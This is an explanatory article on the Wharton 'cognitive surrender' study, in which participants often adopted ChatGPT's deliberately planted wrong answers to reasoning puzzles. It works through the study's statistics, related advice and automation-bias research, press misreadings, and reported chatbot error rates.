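# Following ChatGPT when it is wrong: the Wharton study and later experiments

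## The study behind the headline

Cognitive surrender means adopting an artificial intelligence's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, then both at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, proposed the term in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), a paper on three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. The participants solved short reasoning puzzles. Most could consult ChatGPT in an on-screen window, and Shaw and Nave had secretly arranged for it to get some of the puzzles wrong. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, participants who consulted it and received a wrong answer submitted that answer 79.8 percent of the time. Participants with access to ChatGPT did better than those working alone when it was right, and worse when it was wrong.

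Many readers learned of this result from a headline on the technology news site Futurism, which said that most people just do what ChatGPT tells them, "even if it's totally wrong". The experiments used puzzles with a single correct answer, while the headline's wording would also cover advice about medicine, money and quarrels with relatives.

### Publication and press coverage

Shaw and Nave dated the paper 11 January 2026 and posted it on SSRN, a website where social scientists share preprints, papers that no journal has yet published. At the time, Nave was an associate professor of marketing and Shaw was a postdoctoral researcher. Romero (2026), a newsletter writer, published an early review, *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, on 23 February. Shaw and Nave also explained the work in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication.

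Tangermann's Futurism article, *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, was online by 28 March 2026 and took most of its quotations from that interview. Ars Technica followed on 3 April with *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026), which opened by dividing AI users into those who check the AI's output and those who routinely hand their critical thinking over to it. On 30 April, the psychology news site PsyPost published Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), which included more of the original result, reporting that relying on the software raised people's accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

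In May, Wharton Executive Education (2026) presented the findings to managers. By June, the coverage had moved beyond arithmetic puzzles. On 20 June, Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender' to describe what happens*, discussed the study alongside apps such as Moot, in which five AI personas vote on a user's life decisions.

The paper still does not seem to have been published in a journal. The Wharton School's page on Steven Shaw, which carried a news item dated 16 November 2026, listed no journal for it. The abstract there matches the January one, including the count of 9,593 trials, so there is no sign of a revision with new data. Shaw had meanwhile become an assistant professor at King's Business School in London.

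New experiments from another group did appear in November. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied people who discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that sometimes argued for the wrong answer. Their results, discussed further below, are relevant to what one should have expected the Wharton study to find.

### What "doing what ChatGPT tells them" meant

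Participants in the Wharton experiments saw a puzzle and, in most conditions, a chat window with ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that the instructions allowed participants to use the AI but did not require it. They could ask it anything, as often as they liked. It behaved as usual unless they asked about the puzzle, in which case it confidently gave either the correct answer or a particular wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants then typed any answer they chose into a text box, and following ChatGPT meant typing the answer it had given.

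No participant received advice on how to live or acted on anything outside the study. In their discussion of limits, Shaw and Nave write that controlled experiments may not carry over to everyday settings, and that puzzles of this type capture one specific form of thinking. They also point out that each participant used the chatbot in only one session, whereas people outside the laboratory use such systems repeatedly and have time to learn where they fail.

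In the Wharton study, Shaw and Nave wrote the chatbot's wrong answers into hidden instructions that specified its response to each puzzle, and participants randomly got either the correct version or the faulty one. Tangermann's Futurism article does not mention this. The caption on its top photograph describes chatbot information that is "entirely made up", which most readers will take to mean hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements unprompted. The article opens with a BBC study in which, by Tangermann's account, leading chatbots gave wrong answers 45 percent of the time, so a reader could easily conclude that the Wharton participants had run into ordinary errors of the same kind.

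Planting the errors was a sensible choice because GPT-4o might otherwise have solved nearly all of the puzzles, or failed only on the hard ones. Nobody could then have separated the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of a hard question. Random assignment removes that problem. The experiments measure what people do with a wrong answer, but they don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

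The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT, a set of short questions that the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a correct answer that takes some thought. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents, because 1.10 splits so easily into 1 dollar and 10 cents. But the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball, so if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost 1.10 dollars and the two together 1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, and the two together cost 2*x* + 1. Setting this equal to 1.10 gives 2*x* = 0.10, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat 1.05 dollars. A schoolchild could do the arithmetic. The puzzle is hard because 10 cents already feels like an answer, and a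 person has to distrust it before doing any arithmetic.

Psychologists use such puzzles to separate two ways of thinking. Intuition is fast and takes little effort, and it leads people to answer 10 cents. Deliberation is slow and works through steps, and on many accounts it starts only when a person notices a conflict or feels unsure. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the two as System 1 and System 2, and the Wharton paper's title plays on the book's. Shaw and Nave concede that the division is simplistic and has critics, but they build on it by adding AI as a "System 3" outside the brain.

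The bat-and-ball problem illustrates the type of question, but Shaw and Nave used seven items adapted from *Beyond the Bat and the Ball* (Manfredi and Nave, 2022), which reworded the test's questions because so many people knew the originals. Someone who remembers "5 cents" from a magazine can answer without intuition or deliberation. Participants typed their answers instead of choosing from a list, which makes lucky guesses rare.

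Each question on the test has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind, and Shaw and Nave used that answer as the chatbot's error. On a puzzle like the bat and the ball, the faulty chatbot would answer 10 cents and explain why. Romero aptly described this kind of answer as wrong in a way that feels right. The experiment is therefore a demanding test of scrutiny, since participants get no warning from the chatbot or from their own first impression. It is also a special case, because many people would have made the same error without the chatbot. Fewer would presumably have accepted an absurd answer, such as a ball that costs 40 dollars.

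Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, meaning they put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before collecting the data. Others can check the paper against that record, which gives some assurance that Shaw and Nave planned the main comparisons and didn't pick out a convenient result afterwards. Preregistration doesn't help settle whether "surrender" is the right word for what the participants did, because that depends on what went on in their minds before they typed.

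### What earlier research led people to expect

Long before chatbots, psychologists had a standard way of studying advice. A participant, the "judge", first makes an estimate. The judge then hears an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. Researchers often express the result as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a river is 1,000 kilometres long, the adviser says 1,600, and the judge settles on 1,200. The judge has moved 200 of a possible 600 kilometres, which gives the advice a weight of one third. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the adviser and 1 if the judge adopts the adviser's figure. With human advisers, the average is typically around a third, though it varies a good deal between tasks. A common explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons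 behind their own estimate but can only guess at the adviser's.

Several studies reviewed by Jones and colleagues found that judges rely more on advisers who have been accurate in the past. In some cases, judges adjusted how much they relied on an adviser without being told the correct answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own.

The figures of a third and four in five measure different things. A judge estimating a river's length can move part of the way toward the advice, but someone answering a CRT puzzle has no reason to split the difference between 5 cents and 10. A judge also commits to an estimate before hearing any advice, while the Wharton participants could consult the chatbot before they had an answer of their own to defend.

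Evidence on how people respond to advice from machines was mixed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency they named algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Their participants frequently preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's in structured tasks. Shaw and Nave cite both results.

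Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than their names suggest, because aversion in the 2015 sense requires an error that people can see. Participants in the first Wharton experiment were not told whether their answers were right, so those who had not solved a puzzle independently could not tell when the chatbot was wrong. Under those conditions, appreciation seems to predict their behavior better.

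The experiments by Jones and colleagues support this reading. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had a record of arguing for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, Jones and colleagues could not establish that the track record made a difference. A consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 48 percent of the time, and a consistently right one 38 percent. Reliance also started high and fell only as evidence of errors came in, which suggests that the chatbot did not have to earn people's trust.

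In the last of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers, and participants trusted the chatbots 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent. This is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison between the two. People followed human advisers quite often when the question had only two answers and the adviser could argue the case, so the low weights given to advice in older studies are partly due to asking for numerical estimates. None of these percentages can substitute for the Wharton figure, because a chatbot that argues for five minutes does more than one that gives an answer with a short explanation.

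The remaining research, on cockpits and control rooms, found that people tend to check automated aids too little, which psychologists call automation bias. Mosier and Skitka wrote about it in 1996, when the aids were things like warning systems and flight computers. It leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a fault because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false alarm. Entering a chatbot's wrong answer resembles an error of commission. But a pilot's instruments are right nearly all the time, so it is reasonable to trust them by habit, while the Wharton chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles. The participants did not know that, and many presumably relied on the trust in ChatGPT they had formed elsewhere.

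This older work gave reason to expect that people would often accept a machine's wrong answer to a puzzle, at least while nobody told them it was wrong. Shaw and Nave had also predicted that participants would consult the chatbot frequently and adopt its answers, and that their accuracy would rise and fall with the chatbot's. Even so, when Knowledge at Wharton asked what had surprised them, Shaw said that people's readiness to surrender had been "pretty shocking".

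## The first experiment: a chatbot set to be wrong on half the puzzles

Shaw and Nave ran their first experiment in a university laboratory, where 359 participants attempted the same seven puzzles in private cubicles. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to work without a chatbot, as a baseline for the share of puzzles people get right on their own. The other 238 had a ChatGPT window inside the survey, which they could use or ignore. This group was about twice as large, presumably because it had to supply data on both correct and incorrect advice.

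### The hidden instructions

The chatbot's hidden instructions were a seed prompt, text that software sends to a language model along with the user's messages but does not display. A trial is one participant's attempt at one puzzle. The trial is called accurate if the chatbot was set to give the correct answer and faulty if it was set to give the wrong one, whether or not the participant asked it.

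The prompt covered only the puzzle on the screen. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw says that participants could have talked to the chatbot about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards. This probably helped the deception, since a chatbot that could only give one answer would soon have seemed fake.

The computer made a new random choice for each puzzle, so most participants had a mixture of accurate and faulty trials. This largely cancels out differences in people's ability and in the puzzles' difficulty. "Half the puzzles" is an average, though. If every choice was an independent coin toss, about 55 percent of participants had three or four faulty trials out of seven, and roughly one in 128 had only faulty ones.

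After the last puzzle, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers on a slider from 0 to 100. They then filled in short questionnaires on their trust in AI and their thinking habits, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave also ran the experiment online with 81 people to see whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. The figures below exclude these online participants.

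### Asking and following

| | No chatbot | Accurate trials | Faulty trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant consulted the chatbot | n/a | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Participant who consulted it submitted its answer | n/a | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Participant answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot about equally often on accurate and faulty trials, as one would expect, since they could not tell before asking whether its answer would be correct.

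The second row gives the follow rate, which is how often participants submitted the chatbot's answer when they consulted it. It was 79.8 percent on faulty trials, which Shaw rounded up to "over 80%" in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*. The follow rate excludes trials on which participants didn't consult the chatbot, and the next section shows how much that affects the headline result.

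An override means consulting the chatbot and then submitting a different answer. Participants overrode 20.2 percent of the wrong answers and 7.3 percent of the correct ones. If they had copied the chatbot's answers without thinking, the two rates would have been the same. So some of them were checking, or at least had an answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's, but participants still submitted the chatbot's answer in most cases where it was wrong.

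Shaw and Nave express the difference between the two override rates as an odds ratio, a measure they use for most of their results. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of an override were 20.2/79.8, or about 0.25, on faulty trials and 7.3/92.7, or about 0.08, on accurate ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.2, where 1 would mean no difference.

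The published ratio is higher, at 4.19. It comes from a statistical model that accounts for overriding being more common among some people and on some puzzles. The model estimates how the odds change for a given person on a given puzzle, which usually gives a ratio further from 1 than one calculated from overall percentages. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.03 to 8.65. It is wide because people rarely rejected a correct answer; the percentages imply only about 33 such cases in the whole experiment.

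### Accuracy above and below the baseline

People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Accuracy was 25.2 percentage points higher on accurate trials and 14.3 points lower on faulty ones. (The paper's abstract gives the loss as 15 points.)

On the Capitol Forum call, Nave said that the gain was to be expected "no matter what people do", since good advice helps. Nave considered the loss the key finding. If everyone had solved each puzzle first and trusted their own answer whenever the chatbot disagreed, its wrong answers would have done no harm, and accuracy on faulty trials would have stayed near 45.8 percent. Accuracy fell well below that, so some people who would have solved a puzzle alone must have got it wrong because they consulted the chatbot.

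Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes the 25-point gain as what happened when participants consulted the AI and it was correct. But the 71.0 percent covers all accurate trials, including the many on which the participant left the chatbot alone. A rough calculation confirms this:

- Participants asked the chatbot and took its correct answer on 0.544 × 0.927 = 50.4 percent of accurate trials.
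- They did not ask on 45.6 percent of accurate trials. If they solved those puzzles at the unaided rate, that adds 0.456 × 0.458 = 20.9 percent.
- The total is 71.3 percent, almost exactly the observed figure.

The accuracy figures count every trial, whether or not the participant consulted a chatbot. People who consult a chatbot differ from people who don't, and they may consult it on the puzzles they find hardest, so comparing only the trials on which they asked would mix those differences with the effect of the advice. Counting every trial avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned who had a chatbot and which trials had faulty advice.

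Participants answered correctly on 71.0 percent of accurate trials and 31.5 percent of faulty ones, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Shaw and Nave describe the same gap as about 14 times lower odds of answering correctly on faulty trials, which is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Converting the percentages to odds gives 2.45 and 0.46, which differ by a factor of 5.3. Their statistical model, which accounts for differences between people and between puzzles, raises that factor to about 14.

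Another summary they give is Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √0.710 − 2 arcsin √0.315 ≈ 2.00 − 1.19 = 0.81

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 or more large. This effect meets that threshold, and it is also clear from the raw percentages.

### Confidence

Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Nave told The Capitol Forum that this higher confidence was the second signature of surrender, after the loss of accuracy, and that people were "confidently wrong".

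The chatbot group had some reason to feel more confident, because it did slightly better overall. With equal numbers of accurate and faulty trials, its accuracy comes to about 51 percent, some 5 points above the baseline. Its confidence was 11.7 points higher, about twice the gain in accuracy. If one reads the confidence slider as a guess at the percentage of correct answers, people working alone already overestimated themselves by about 20 points, and people with the chatbot did so by about 26.

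Shaw and Nave also tested whether confidence fell as people encountered more faulty trials, and found no significant decline. They estimated that confidence dropped by 1.14 points with each additional faulty trial, with a confidence interval from a drop of 2.88 to a rise of 0.61. This does not establish that the wrong answers left people's confidence unchanged, because the interval includes a drop of nearly 3 points per faulty trial, which would make a noticeable difference between someone with two faulty trials and someone with five.

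A single confidence rating for seven puzzles also can't show how sure a participant felt about any one of them. Someone might have felt certain about five answers and doubtful about the two that the chatbot got wrong, so the first experiment alone cannot establish Dolan's claim that access to the chatbot inflated confidence even when the advice was completely wrong. Shaw and Nave didn't ask about confidence on each puzzle until their third experiment.

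### Who followed the wrong answers

Shaw and Nave used the questionnaires and the intelligence test to find out which participants were most likely to go along with a wrong answer. The table gives their odds ratios for three traits. Each ratio shows how the odds change when a person scores one standard deviation higher on the trait, roughly the difference between an average scorer and someone ahead of 84 percent of the group.

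| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Following it once consulted | Answering correctly on faulty trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |

For trust and fluid intelligence, the middle column refers to following wrong answers. A follow rate of 79.8 percent corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 3.47 gives a follow rate of about 93 percent for a person with high trust in AI, while multiplying them by 0.23 gives a little under 50 percent for a person with high fluid intelligence. These figures are rough because the ratios come from a model that adjusts for person and puzzle, but they suggest that people differ widely around the average of four in five.

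The result for fluid intelligence is easy to understand. A person who can solve the puzzle can compare the chatbot's answer with the correct one, instead of having at best a vague suspicion that it is wrong. The same ability would also raise accuracy on trials where the participant never consulted the chatbot.

Trust is harder to interpret because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Trust may well have led people to accept wrong answers, but catching the chatbot in an elementary mistake could also have led people to report less trust. Either would produce the same association. Measuring trust before the first puzzle would have helped to separate the two explanations, though it might also have made participants suspicious of the chatbot.

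Need for cognition is the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. People who scored higher on it consulted the chatbot less and did better on faulty trials, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably more likely to reject its answer. The estimate of 0.74 is in that direction, but its confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.51 includes both a strong protective effect and a moderate harmful one. In this experiment, their advantage may have come mostly from working on the puzzles without the chatbot. Dolan, describing the first experiment, wrote that such people recognized and rejected the wrong outputs more often. The experiment did not establish this, although Shaw and Nave did find a relation of this kind when they pooled all three experiments.

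The researchers also measured the need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. This trait made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how often people consulted the chatbot. People who scored higher were more likely to follow the chatbot once they had consulted it, with an odds ratio of 2.11, but the interval starts at 1.05, so this is weak evidence. The study tested several traits against several outcomes, so one result of that strength could easily occur by chance.

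The traits were only weakly correlated, at most 0.19 in either direction, so high trust in AI did not simply reflect low intelligence or a dislike of thinking.

### Why the chatbot was live and optional

Researchers could study the same question more cheaply by printing a puzzle with an "AI-generated answer" beneath it and asking people what they would reply. Shaw told Dolan that this differs from letting people decide "whether, when, and how to consult a live AI assistant". Shaw thinks a study of surrender has to let researchers observe whether people open the chat, what they ask, and whether they follow or override the reply. Shaw also thinks researchers should randomize only the chatbot's accuracy on the item under study.

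Shaw and Nave let participants choose whether to consult the chatbot. This allowed them to find that participants did not consult it on nearly half of the puzzles, and that people with more trust in AI consulted it more. Printing the chatbot's answer with each puzzle would have shown it to everyone, including people who would never have asked for it. It may also have suggested to participants that the researchers expected them to use the answer.

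Optional use has a drawback, however, because the follow rate describes only people who chose to ask, on the puzzles where they chose to ask. The others might not have followed a wrong answer as often if they had seen one. A study that showed the answer to everyone could measure that directly. AI advice also seems able to have a strong effect without a live chatbot. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people became much less willing to withhold an answer whether they had requested the advice or simply saw it displayed. Shaw's requirements matter most for finding out how often people turn to a chatbot.

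Nave told Knowledge at Wharton that the method gives researchers a clear way to measure cognitive surrender and to test ways of reducing it. The method directly measures whether people submit the chatbot's answer, but it is a less direct measure of how much they scrutinize that answer. A participant who read the rationale carefully and was convinced would produce the same data as one who copied the number at once.

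### From puzzles to other questions

Shaw described the experiments to Dolan as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. In the paper, Shaw and Nave call for tests of other kinds of thinking, such as reasoning about probability, everyday decisions and moral judgment, and for field studies of financial apps, online health services and shopping recommendations. They add that being held accountable, or having other people present, might change how readily someone surrenders.

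It is hard to guess whether people would follow wrong advice more or less often when making real decisions. On the Capitol Forum call, Shaw pointed out that the puzzles were simple and that participants could easily check the chatbot's answers. Few questions about health or money are as easy to check, so people might follow wrong advice on them more often. But a mistake in the laboratory had no consequences outside it, and people facing a real decision can ask someone else, look for another source or wait.

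The choice of chatbot is probably a smaller concern. Shaw said on the same call that the theory is about artificial cognition in general and that the experiments used ChatGPT because it was available. Because the answers were fixed in advance, the model's own ability had little effect on the results. The tone or length of its explanations could still affect how many people believed them.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment took place in a single session, so it could not show how reliance on AI changes over time. Shaw suggested to The Capitol Forum that surrender can develop gradually, as when a person gives an AI some coding to do, likes the result, and then starts to rely on it in areas where it is less dependable, such as mental health. This is plausible, but Shaw and Nave leave open whether trust grows or fades with experience.

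## What the 80 percent figure counts

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8 percent of the faulty trials. When they did, they submitted its wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives the share of all faulty trials on which someone asked for the wrong answer and then used it:

0.528 × 0.798 = 0.421

This is about 42 percent, little more than half the headline figure. It and the other estimates derived below are new calculations from the percentages that Shaw and Nave published, not results they reported. The 238 participants with a chatbot had about 830 faulty trials between them. They consulted it on about 440 of these and submitted its answer on about 350.

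Both percentages are correct, but they are shares of different totals. When people asked the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they submitted that answer 79.8 percent of the time. The 42 percent figure is lower because it also counts the times people had the faulty chatbot available but didn't ask it. An employer deciding whether to give staff a chatbot would want something closer to the 42 percent figure. Neither figure measures how many questions people got wrong because of the chatbot that they would otherwise have got right.

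### Errors people would have made anyway

The chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake the puzzles tempt people to make, and people working alone got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong. Someone who already believed the ball cost 10 cents, asked the chatbot, read "10 cents" and typed it in would count as having followed the chatbot, even though it had not changed their answer. Nobody can identify these cases because participants did not record an answer before opening the chat.

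The results still allow an estimate of how often a wrong answer from the chatbot replaced a correct one. On faulty trials, participants with the chatbot got 68.5 percent of the puzzles wrong, 14.3 percentage points more than people working alone. They took a wrong answer from the chatbot on 42.1 percent of these trials. Dividing 14.3 by 42.1 gives about a third, so roughly one in three of the wrong answers they took replaced a correct answer, and the rest replaced errors they would have made anyway.

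The one-in-three estimate is a net figure. If a suspicious reply made some people think harder and solve a puzzle they would otherwise have missed, the chatbot's wrong answers displaced more correct ones than the estimate indicates. The estimate also leaves out any harm other than lost accuracy. For example, a person who would have been wrong anyway may become more certain of the error after the chatbot confirms it.

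### Harm and gain per consultation

The loss of 14.3 points is an average over all faulty trials, including the 47.2 percent on which the participant never saw the wrong answer. If the chatbot did harm only when people consulted it, the whole loss came from the other 52.8 percent. The same reasoning applies to the gain of 25.2 points on accurate trials, where people consulted it 54.4 percent of the time:

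- Harm per consultation when the chatbot was wrong: 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points
- Gain per consultation when the chatbot was right: 25.2 / 0.544 ≈ 46 points

Medical researchers make the same adjustment when some patients offered a drug in a trial never take it. They compare average outcomes for everyone offered the drug with those for everyone not offered it, then divide the difference by the share of the first group who took it. This preserves the benefit of random assignment.

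Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was right answered correctly 92.7 percent of the time. Subtracting the 46-point gain suggests they would have solved about 46 percent of those puzzles alone. If they would also have solved about 46 percent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, the 27-point loss left them solving about 19 percent. This fits the override rate, since they could be correct only by rejecting the wrong answer, and they did so 20.2 percent of the time.

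These estimates are less precise than they look. Given the published standard errors, the harm per consultation could be roughly 18 to 36 points and the gain roughly 38 to 55. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because the standard errors appear to treat one person's seven answers as if they came from seven different people.

### Whether an unopened chat window matters

The estimates per consultation assume that a chat window has no effect on people who leave it closed. But knowing that help is available could make people try less hard, or the window could distract them.

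The accurate trials provide a check. As calculated earlier, accuracy on them was almost exactly what it would have been if people who did not ask had solved puzzles at the unaided rate. Working backwards from the observed accuracy gives their actual rate:

(0.710 − 0.544 × 0.927) / 0.456 ≈ 0.45

This is about 45 percent, against 45.8 percent for people who had no chatbot at all.

The two follow-up experiments support the same conclusion. In both, Shaw and Nave provided a chat window with every puzzle except one, which they chose at random as a baseline. They also looked separately at "Independents", participants who had used the chatbot once or never. Under ordinary conditions in the second experiment, Independents solved 51.5 percent of the puzzles that came with a chat window, compared with a baseline of 46.9 percent. In the third experiment, the figures were 44.7 and 42.4 percent.

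None of this proves the assumption. Independents chose not to use the chatbot, and in the second experiment they scored higher on need for cognition than the people who used it more, though not on fluid intelligence. They might have done even better without the chatbot window on the screen. In the second experiment, the odds of a correct answer were 1.30 times as high for Independents, but this estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.03.

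A small effect from the closed window would change these figures only slightly. If it lowered accuracy by 2 points, the harm per consultation would be about 25 points instead of 27, and the gain would be about 48 instead of 46.

### The break-even point

A chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having. Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which it is right. If people use it as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy will be 71.0 percent on those puzzles and 31.5 percent on the rest, which gives an average of

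71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 31.5 + 39.5*p*

Having the chatbot makes no difference to the average score when this equals the unaided 45.8 percent, which happens at *p* = 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36 percent. At higher values of *p*, having the chatbot raises the average score.

| Chatbot is right on | Accuracy with access | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of puzzles | 31.5% | −14.3 points |
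| 20% | 39.4% | −6.4 |
| 36.2% | 45.8% | 0 |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 51.3% | +5.5 |
| 80% | 63.1% | +17.3 |
| 95% | 69.0% | +23.2 |
| 100% | 71.0% | +25.2 |

The three accuracy figures already include any effect of an unopened chat window, so the break-even point does not depend on what that effect is. The break-even point has a wide margin of error, from about 26 to 46 percent.

A chatbot that is wrong more often than right could still help, because people working alone solved only about 46 percent of the puzzles. If participants had copied every reply, the chatbot would have needed to be right about that often to help. The actual threshold is lower because participants did some checking and rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones.

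The threshold therefore depends on the user. Someone who solves 90 percent of such puzzles alone would score lower by copying every answer from a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. That is reasonable for a puzzle score, but a person asking about drug doses might sensibly give up many small gains to avoid one serious error.

### Why people might behave differently at other error rates

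Only the 50 percent row of the table describes something Shaw and Nave observed. The other rows assume that people would consult and follow the chatbot just as often if it were more or less reliable.

That is plausible for a short session in which nobody tells participants whether their answers are right. In the first experiment, people's confidence did not clearly decline as they met more faulty trials, so many of them may not have noticed the errors. It is much less plausible when people learn the correct answers. In the third experiment, participants who received immediate feedback and payment for correct answers overrode 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for those who received neither. With feedback, users would probably quickly lose trust in a chatbot that was wrong on four puzzles out of five, and it would then do less harm than the table suggests.

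Long experience with a reliable chatbot could have the opposite effect. Research on automation bias would predict that people who have seen it give a hundred correct answers are less likely to check the next one. The follow rate for wrong answers could then rise above 79.8 percent, but the average score would hardly change because there would be so few wrong answers to follow. Suppose the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, and people who consult it accept all of its wrong answers while following its correct ones as often as before. Accuracy on the faulty puzzles would fall from 31.5 to about 22 percent, but overall accuracy would fall only from 69.0 to 68.5 percent, which is still higher than without the chatbot.

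The harm from following a chatbot also depends on which questions it gets wrong. The researchers assigned wrong answers at random, whereas a real chatbot presumably makes more mistakes on some questions than on others. If its users would also get those questions wrong, they lose few correct answers by following it. If the mistakes are about things they know well, such as the rules of their own workplace, they have more correct answers to lose but are also more likely to notice the mistakes.

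### Errors in the press reports

Tangermann's Futurism article reports the two follow rates accurately and quotes a sentence from the paper that limits the 79.8 percent to "chat-engaged trials". The surrounding account contains several mistakes. It describes the experiment as "involving 359 participants" and then gives the follow rates as though they applied to all of them, although 121 had no chatbot.

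The article also claims that "over 50 percent of them chose to use the chatbot", where "them" refers to the participants, but the paper's figure is a share of trials. In the second experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.0 percent of the trials where it was available, but 315 of the 485 participants, or 65 percent, used it at least twice.

The headline's "most people" involves the same confusion. An 80 percent follow rate could mean that everyone followed four in five wrong answers, or that four in five people followed every wrong answer and the rest followed none. The published average fits both cases, though the differences by trust and intelligence suggest that some people followed wrong answers far more readily than others.

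Constantin writes in The Next Web that participants "accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time". The article does not mention that this figure covers only the trials on which they consulted the chatbot, in one of three experiments. It is based on 238 of the paper's 1,372 participants, and the rate across all the experiments was lower, at 73.2 percent. Constantin also writes that confidence was "11.7% higher" with AI, but it rose by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale, from 65.3 to 77.0, or about 18 percent.

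### How often chatbots are wrong

Futurism says that even the most advanced chatbots give "wrong answers" 45 percent of the time. That figure comes from a study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and graded 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions.

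In the full report, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind. The most common was poor sourcing, such as citing no source or one that did not support the claim, which affected 31 percent of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent. That is the figure closest to "wrong answers", and it is less than half the 45 percent in the article. Gemini raised the overall average, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 36 percent for ChatGPT. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in between 18 and 22 percent of their answers.

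The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), may have encouraged the misreading. Its full title puts the rate at 45 percent, which sounds like a measure of false statements, though the text separates accuracy from sourcing. The broadcasters deliberately used the free versions of the chatbots, as most people do, rather than the most advanced ones. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, the same model as in the Wharton experiments.

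News is also a hard test. Not counting sourcing issues, the journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the most relevant figures for ordinary use when it released GPT-5 in 2025. It measured errors on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. GPT-4o made at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6 percent of its responses. The rate was 11.6 percent for standard GPT-5 and 4.8 percent for the version that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its new models make fewer errors, but its figure for GPT-4o is close to what the broadcasters found on accuracy.

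Newer models seem to do better, though OpenAI's 2026 reports are less informative about everyday error rates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report from July, describes the rate of fabricated facts in simulated ChatGPT traffic as "very low" but notes that the automated judge for this category is imprecise. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol made. But that comparison used conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and OpenAI warns against treating the resulting error rates as typical of normal use.

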